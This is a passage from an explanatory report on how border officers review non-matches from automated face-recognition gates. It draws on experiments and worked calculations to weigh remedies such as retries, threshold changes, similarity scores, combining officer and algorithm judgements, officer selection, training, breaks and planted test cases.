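A better test would have specialists re-examine the images of travellers whom officers admitted after a non-match. At the second airport, 9 of these 1,009 people are impostors. A random sample of 300 would contain between two and three impostors on average, with about a 4 per cent chance of containing none. This is far more practical than the 30,000 checks needed to find three impostors among all arrivals in the earlier example. But the agency would have to keep the images long enough for the review, and the specialists would need to be better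 than the officers at comparing faces. The sample would also exclude impostors whom the gate had matched.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. For a border gate, a checklist could show that the officer has an override button and has completed a training course, but not whether the officer overrides every non-match without looking at the traveller.

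### A safeguard or someone to blame?

Supporters of human review can point out that an officer, unlike a gate, can ask the traveller to look up, inspect another document or listen to an explanation. In the earlier example, officers at the desk admit 1,600 of the 2,000 genuine travellers whom the gates reject. That makes their review a safeguard, even if the same officers miss some impostors.

Critics argue that human review can protect the agency more than the traveller. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues that oversight rules can make a flawed system look acceptable by relying on people to correct errors they often cannot detect.

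Both views can be true of the same desk. Most genuine travellers can help the officer correct a false non-match and have every reason to, but an impostor will try to keep the officer from discovering that the non-match is correct. To catch an impostor, the officer needs enough time, the reason for the gate's referral and the freedom to delay someone without a manager objecting. The British inspections found problems with time and management pressure. If an impostor admitted at a busy desk later committed a serious crime, an inquiry might find a record of the non-match and the name of the officer who let him in, but nothing about the length of the queue or the manager's instructions.

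## What makes operators handle non-matches better?

Reducing false non-matches saves officers the most work, but it doesn't by itself catch more impostors. The most promising way to help officers recognise more of the impostors they see is to pick officers who are good at comparing faces. Short training courses and regular breaks made no measurable difference when researchers tested them.

| Remedy | Main cost | Where the evidence comes from |
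|---|---|---|
| Better pictures at the gate | Equipment, staff to guide travellers | Working gates |
| Retries, lower threshold | More false matches | Border practice, but mostly calculated effects |
| Similarity scores on the officer's screen | More for the officer to interpret | Online experiments |
| Judging the face before seeing the verdict, or combining the two judgements | Extra checks | Experiments |
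| Fingerprints and questions | Time at the desk | Border practice, without measured effects on officers' accuracy |
| Selecting officers by ability | Testing, less flexible rosters | Tests of passport officers and volunteers |
| Training | Staff time | Courses for government and police staff |
| Breaks and rotation | Staff to provide cover | Border practice, laboratory tests |
| Planted test cases | Staff time, more needless stops | Baggage screening, laboratory tests with faces |

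### Fewer false non-matches

A better picture raises a genuine traveller's similarity score but should do little to an impostor's, so it reduces false non-matches without adding many false matches. Telling travellers where to stand and look is a simple way to get better pictures, but the Auckland trial suggests that it has limits. If the gate there had rejected travellers who made a noticeable mistake at the same rate as the others, it would have rejected 22 of them instead of 33, so perfect behaviour would have prevented only about 11 of the 82 rejections.

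Newer photographs would also help little, since ageing raised the median error rate only slightly in NIST's mugshot tests. Making adults renew their passports twice as often would be expensive for such a small gain.

Storing several photographs of each traveller looks more useful, because it greatly reduced the best algorithm's misses in NIST's simulated flights. But if a gate accepts the best of six comparisons, an impostor also gets six chances, so the false match rate (FMR) could be up to six times as high. Weatherford and colleagues suggest putting several photographs in identity documents to help human checkers too.

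Retries have the same drawback. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 genuine travellers fail on their first attempt. Of these, 1,200 fail for a temporary reason, such as a lowered head, and each further attempt succeeds for 80 per cent of those in this group who are still at the gate. The other 800 have old photographs or changed faces and fail every time. Suppose also that there are 10 impostors, all lookalikes, and that the gate matches 30 per cent of them on each attempt.

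| Attempts allowed | Genuine travellers sent to the desk | Impostors sent to the desk | Chance that a non-match is an impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 7.0 | 0.35% |
| 2 | 1,040 | 4.9 | 0.47% |
| 3 | 848 | 3.4 | 0.40% |

The second attempt almost halves the work at the desk, but two more impostors get through the gate. The third saves much less work and makes a non-match weaker evidence than after two attempts. An impostor who fails once is probably more likely to fail again, so fewer may get through than the table shows. An agency could allow another attempt only when the first picture was poor, so an impostor whose first picture was clear would get only one.

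Lowering the threshold affects everyone, including travellers whose pictures were good. Grother notes that the system's owner sets the threshold to implement a policy, and a sensible policy has to take the officers into account. If the gate matches 30 per cent of lookalike impostors and officers recognise 60 per cent of the rest, the border stops 42 per cent of them. If a lower threshold means the gate matches 40 per cent, the border stops only 36 per cent, unless the shorter queue helps officers recognise more. They would have to recognise 70 per cent to make up the difference.

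The threshold matters much less for impostors who use a random stranger's passport. If the FMR rose from 0.1 to 1 per cent, officers could make up for it by recognising 60.5 per cent of these impostors instead of 60. But a 1 per cent FMR would exceed Frontex's limit, and an agency that doesn't know how many impostors are lookalikes would be taking a considerable risk by allowing it.

### Showing a score instead of a verdict

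The officer may see only "match" or "non-match", without the similarity score. Showing the score could help because a result is more likely to be wrong when the score is close to the threshold.

Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*. They recruited Londoners online and showed them 160 pairs of male faces, whose ethnic mix followed London's census. Of these pairs, 16 (10 per cent) were mismatches. The algorithm classified all 160 pairs correctly, and the researchers added no artificial mistakes. They told participants that about 10 per cent of the pairs would be mismatches and that the algorithm had been over 99.9 per cent accurate in earlier tests.

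Participants judged each pair without help, on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same". They then saw it again with the computer's result and answered again. In one experiment, 54 people saw a similarity score from 0 to 1 and knew that 0.5 was the threshold. In the other, 56 people saw only "match" or "mismatch".

Both kinds of result improved people's sensitivity by almost the same amount. Nobody got every pair right, although they could have by always following the computer. People who saw only verdicts were more inclined to answer "same", so they missed more mismatches.

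People who saw scores also changed their minds much more when the score was far from the threshold than when it was close. Those who saw verdicts changed their minds by about the same amount for all pairs, so they were too confident about the pairs for which the algorithm's verdict was least certain. Mueller and colleagues recommend always showing users the score.

That recommendation calls for caution for two reasons. The researchers ran the experiments one after the other instead of randomly assigning people to them. They also tested 111 people who saw no computer results, and this group's criterion did not differ significantly from the verdict group's unaided criterion. The scores may therefore have reduced people's ordinary tendency to answer "same", and the verdicts may not have created it.

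The more serious limitation for border control is that the algorithm never made a mistake. Every "mismatch" it reported was correct, whereas nearly every non-match at a gate is false, so the experiment can't show whether a score helps an officer recognise a false non-match.

Studies that included wrong verdicts found little or no benefit from showing scores. In the experiment by Kokje and colleagues, the pairs that the algorithm got wrong tended to have scores close to the threshold. Participants could have used this as a warning but didn't. The researchers suggest that a score shown with a verdict makes people more confident in the verdict, while a score alone encourages them to judge for themselves.

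At a border, the usefulness of a score would depend on what kind of impostors there are. Suppose that, of the 2,000 genuine travellers who get a non-match, 1,500 have scores just below the threshold and 500 have scores far below it. If 2 of the 10 impostors are in the higher group and 8 in the lower, about 1 in 750 people in the higher group is an impostor, compared with 1 in 64 in the lower group, so the officer should spend more time on the low scores. But if most impostors are lookalikes, and 8 of the 10 are in the higher group, the figures become about 1 in 190 and 1 in 250. An officer who relaxed on seeing a near miss would then be giving less scrutiny to the group with the higher share of impostors.

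A bad picture can also produce a very low score, so the officer would need to see the image quality as well.

### Judging the face first

An officer who compares the faces before seeing the gate's result can't be swayed by it. This is easy to arrange in an experiment but harder at the referrals desk, where the officer knows the gate rejected something because the traveller has been sent there.

An agency could hide the reason for referral until the officer had recorded a judgement, but if three-quarters of referrals are face failures, the officer can guess. To make guessing harder, the agency could also send some matched travellers to the desk at random. In the earlier example, 72 of the 96 referrals an hour were face failures, so adding 72 matched travellers would make the two groups equally common. At two minutes each, the extra checks would occupy 2.4 more officers. That is a lot of staff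 time for removing one source of bias, although the checks might occasionally expose an impostor whom the gate had matched.

The officer would still need to know the reason afterwards, because a failed face check is much stronger evidence of an impostor than an unexplained rejection.

Judging first may not remove the influence of earlier verdicts either. In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, everyone judged each pair before seeing its result, but the first judgements of the group that saw only verdicts already leaned towards "same" in the first 40 pairs. Officers who have seen thousands of false non-matches will bring that experience to the next traveller, even before the screen shows a result. The experiment had no group that saw the verdict first, so it doesn't show how much judging first helps.

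### Combining the two judgements

An agency could have software combine the officer's independent rating with the similarity score, instead of asking the officer to weigh the gate's result. This works only if the officer and the algorithm tend to make different mistakes.

Suppose an algorithm misjudges 5 of 100 pairs and an officer misjudges 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, the officer will be right about 4 of the algorithm's 5 errors. But they will disagree about 23 pairs in total, so always siding with the officer would add more errors than it fixed. If the officer is confident about those 4 pairs and the algorithm is not, combining their ratings can correct some of the algorithm's errors. If the officer misjudges the same 5 pairs as the algorithm, combining the ratings can't correct any of them.

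People and algorithms fall between these extremes. For matching pairs, Mueller and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between the algorithm's similarity scores and people's own ratings. Edakoth and colleagues' results also suggest that people struggle with many of the faces that algorithms confuse.

Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, tested combining human and algorithm judgments statistically. They used existing data from 73 people, including 27 forensic face examiners and 32 students, who had each rated 84 pairs of faces on a five-point scale. They converted an algorithm's scores to the same scale and averaged them with each person's ratings.

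They measured accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen matching pair is rated more likely to show the same person than a randomly chosen mismatched pair. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ratings give 1.

| Method | Average AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.947 | – |
| Algorithm combined with every person | 0.962 | 0.874 |
| Algorithm combined only with people of similar accuracy | 0.969 | 0.947 |

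Combining each person's ratings with the algorithm's helped on average, but for 18 of the 73 people the result was worse than the algorithm alone. The closer a person's accuracy was to the algorithm's, the more the combination helped. Adding a person's ratings could still improve on the algorithm if their AUC was up to about 0.092 below the algorithm's. In the last row, the algorithm decided alone whenever the gap was larger than that.

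An agency couldn't simply adopt the 0.092 cut-off. Phillips and colleagues chose it and measured its success on the same data. In a second test, with 184 people and a different algorithm, the best cut-off was 0.188. The algorithm in the main test dates from 2015, and current ones leave much less room for improvement. Letting the algorithm decide alone would also be a bad rule at the referrals desk, because it would stop all 2,000 genuine travellers whom the gate had failed to match.

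An old photograph is one example of a shared cause of error. In the earlier example, Officer A's doubt after a non-match raised the chance of an impostor to 3.4 per cent. Suppose that he doubts 30 per cent of genuine travellers instead of 10 per cent when their photographs are old, but is no better at recognising impostors. His doubt then raises the chance only to about 1.2 per cent, because his agreement with the gate is partly due to the same poor photograph.

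Phillips and colleagues also combined the ratings of two people. In the main test, carefully chosen pairs did about as well as the selective combination with the algorithm, but in the second test they did less well. Random pairs did far worse than chosen ones. A second officer would double the staff time for every comparison. *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad* reports that combining several decisions by the same person improves accuracy, which would avoid the need for a second officer, but an officer with two minutes per traveller would find it hard to make several fresh judgements.

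### Evidence other than the face

Fingerprints can correct a false non-match because an old photograph doesn't affect the fingerprint check. In the earlier calculation for the Entry/Exit System, fingerprints cleared nearly all the genuine visitors who had failed the face check. A second face recognition system at the desk helps much less, because the same photograph may cause both systems to fail.

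Questions can help in a similar way. Suppose a few questions about the traveller's passport details and journey raise suspicion about 60 per cent of impostors and 5 per cent of genuine travellers. Officer A questions only the 200 genuine travellers and 7 impostors whose faces he doubts. About 10 genuine travellers and 4 impostors remain suspects, so the chance that a suspect is an impostor rises from 3.4 to about 30 per cent.

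But the other three impostors have talked their way through, so good answers should reduce the officer's suspicion without settling the matter on their own. If each interview takes a minute, questioning the 207 people takes about three and a half hours of staff time, compared with 33 hours for questioning everyone with a non-match. The success rates are invented, and an impostor who has prepared well could do much better.

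Examining the passport is less useful when an impostor has a genuine one, and it may distract the officer from the face. Weatherford and colleagues suspect that some checkers verify the document and then assume it belongs to the person presenting it. The passport itself may encourage this assumption, because the passport-style frame mentioned earlier makes people more likely to answer "same", according to The Psychologist. Showing the chip photograph on a plain screen might reduce the bias.

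*When experience does not promote expertise* gives another reason for caution about equipment. It tested 403 security staff and bartenders who checked IDs at work. Those who used digital aids in their jobs, ranging from tools for checking watermarks to face databases, accepted mismatches about 12 percentage points more often than those who didn't, in a test where neither group had aids. This doesn't prove that the aids caused the mistakes, because less able checkers may have been more likely to have aids at work.

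### Choosing officers

A short test can identify many of the people who are good at comparing faces. White and colleagues gave 30 Sydney passport officers the Glasgow Face Matching Test, which has 40 pairs of photographs. Of these, 28 had also compared photographs with people standing at their desks. Those with higher test scores had been better at spotting wrong photographs in person (rank correlation 0.43). Test scores did not predict how often they accepted the right photographs, probably because almost everyone did well on those.

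The study tested only 28 officers, so the true correlation could be much weaker or stronger. But other research has found that people's scores are stable when they repeat such tests, and White and colleagues argue that selection would immediately and substantially improve security.

The best candidates are super-recognisers, roughly the top 2 per cent of people at recognising faces. In *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching*, 317 of them outperformed 452 people of ordinary ability. Some police forces already use super-recognisers. But they are rare, and Weatherford and colleagues note that they may not know they are unusually good.

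An agency could catch more impostors by reassigning its existing staff. Suppose five officers recognise 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 per cent of impostors. Together they would stop 60 per cent if they took equal turns at the referrals desk, and 75 per cent if only the best two worked there. The other three could guide travellers or look out for children at risk, which require different skills.

The test used to select officers also has to count how often they wrongly reject genuine travellers. Otherwise the agency might choose officers who answer "different" to almost everything, and queues would soon grow.

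### Training

Agencies that can't choose their officers usually train them instead. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed 11 courses from organisations including police, passport and border agencies. All of them taught feature-by-feature comparison, but fewer than half mentioned that comparing faces is difficult.

The researchers tested four of the courses by measuring accuracy before and after.

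| Course | Trainees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two one-hour online courses | 60 students | No improvement |
| Half-day course in person | 204 Australian government staff | No improvement |
| Three-day course in person | 32 staff of a British police service | Small improvement, not on every test |

The half-day course did not improve accuracy even among staff without earlier training. This suggests that it did not fail merely because the trainees, who had worked in face comparison for an average of seven years, had little left to learn. Yet 93 per cent of the trainees believed they had become more accurate. A course like this could do harm if it makes officers more confident about overruling the gate without making them better at it.

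Simple instructions may be more useful than a general course. *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy* reports a benefit from telling people which features to compare. In *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching*, directing people to three internal facial features improved accuracy whether mismatches were rare or common. Studies differ on whether the ears, eyebrows, lips or chin are the best features to compare. One successful method requires rating 11 features, which would take too long at a border, but rating three might be practical.

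Feedback seems to help in some training, but as the earlier experiments showed, it can make people more inclined to answer "same" if nearly all the practice pairs match. *When experience does not promote expertise* tested several forms of feedback, including some designed to prevent this, and none reliably helped people detect rare mismatches. Practice with equal numbers of matches and mismatches would avoid that problem, but what officers learn might not carry over to a desk where nearly every traveller is genuine. The researchers recommend varied photographs, guidance from experienced colleagues and an emphasis on accuracy over speed.

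### Breaks and rotation

Border Force suggested two remedies for tiredness, which Alenezi, Bindemann and colleagues tested at the University of Kent in *Face matching in a long task* (2015). In the first experiment, 25 students judged 1,000 pairs of faces, with a five-minute break after every 200. Accuracy began at just over 80 per cent for both matches and mismatches. By the end, the students spotted just over half of the mismatches, while their accuracy on matches had risen. The students given breaks did no better than another 25 who had no enforced breaks.

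In the second experiment, 25 new students moved to a different room after every 200 pairs, to imitate officers switching desks. That did not prevent the decline either.

The first 200 pairs took an average of 17 minutes, and students' accuracy on mismatches had already fallen to 73 per cent around the first break. A one-hour limit on monitoring would not have prevented this early decline, even if managers had enforced it. But the students only compared difficult pairs, whereas officers also talk to travellers and deal with faults. Breaks may help officers with those other parts of the job, so the experiment is a weak reason to abolish them.

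### Planted test cases

In airport baggage screening, software adds fake weapons to the X-ray images, and screeners find out afterwards whether they spotted them. A border agency could test operators in a similar way by sending a colleague to the desk with someone else's passport.

This might keep officers alert by making impostors less rare. For the officer in the earlier example, who sees 20 non-matches per shift, one planted impostor per shift would raise the share of impostors at the desk from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 19.

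In laboratory experiments, Papesh and colleagues found that short bursts of mismatches had at best a slight and temporary effect. Regular test cases spread over months might work better, but the experiments did not include them.

Test cases would be more valuable for measuring performance. After 100 shifts, an officer would have faced about 10 real impostors, and the agency might know only about those he caught, but it would know the result of all 100 test cases. If he recognised 60, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, small enough to identify a very weak officer or a serious decline across a whole team.

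The test impostors would need to resemble the passport holders, because officers given easy cases could learn to look only for obvious differences. If officers knew about the tests, they might become stricter without getting better at comparing faces. Like Officer B, they would then catch more impostors but also stop many more genuine travellers. The agency would therefore need to track how many planted impostors and how many genuine travellers each officer stopped.
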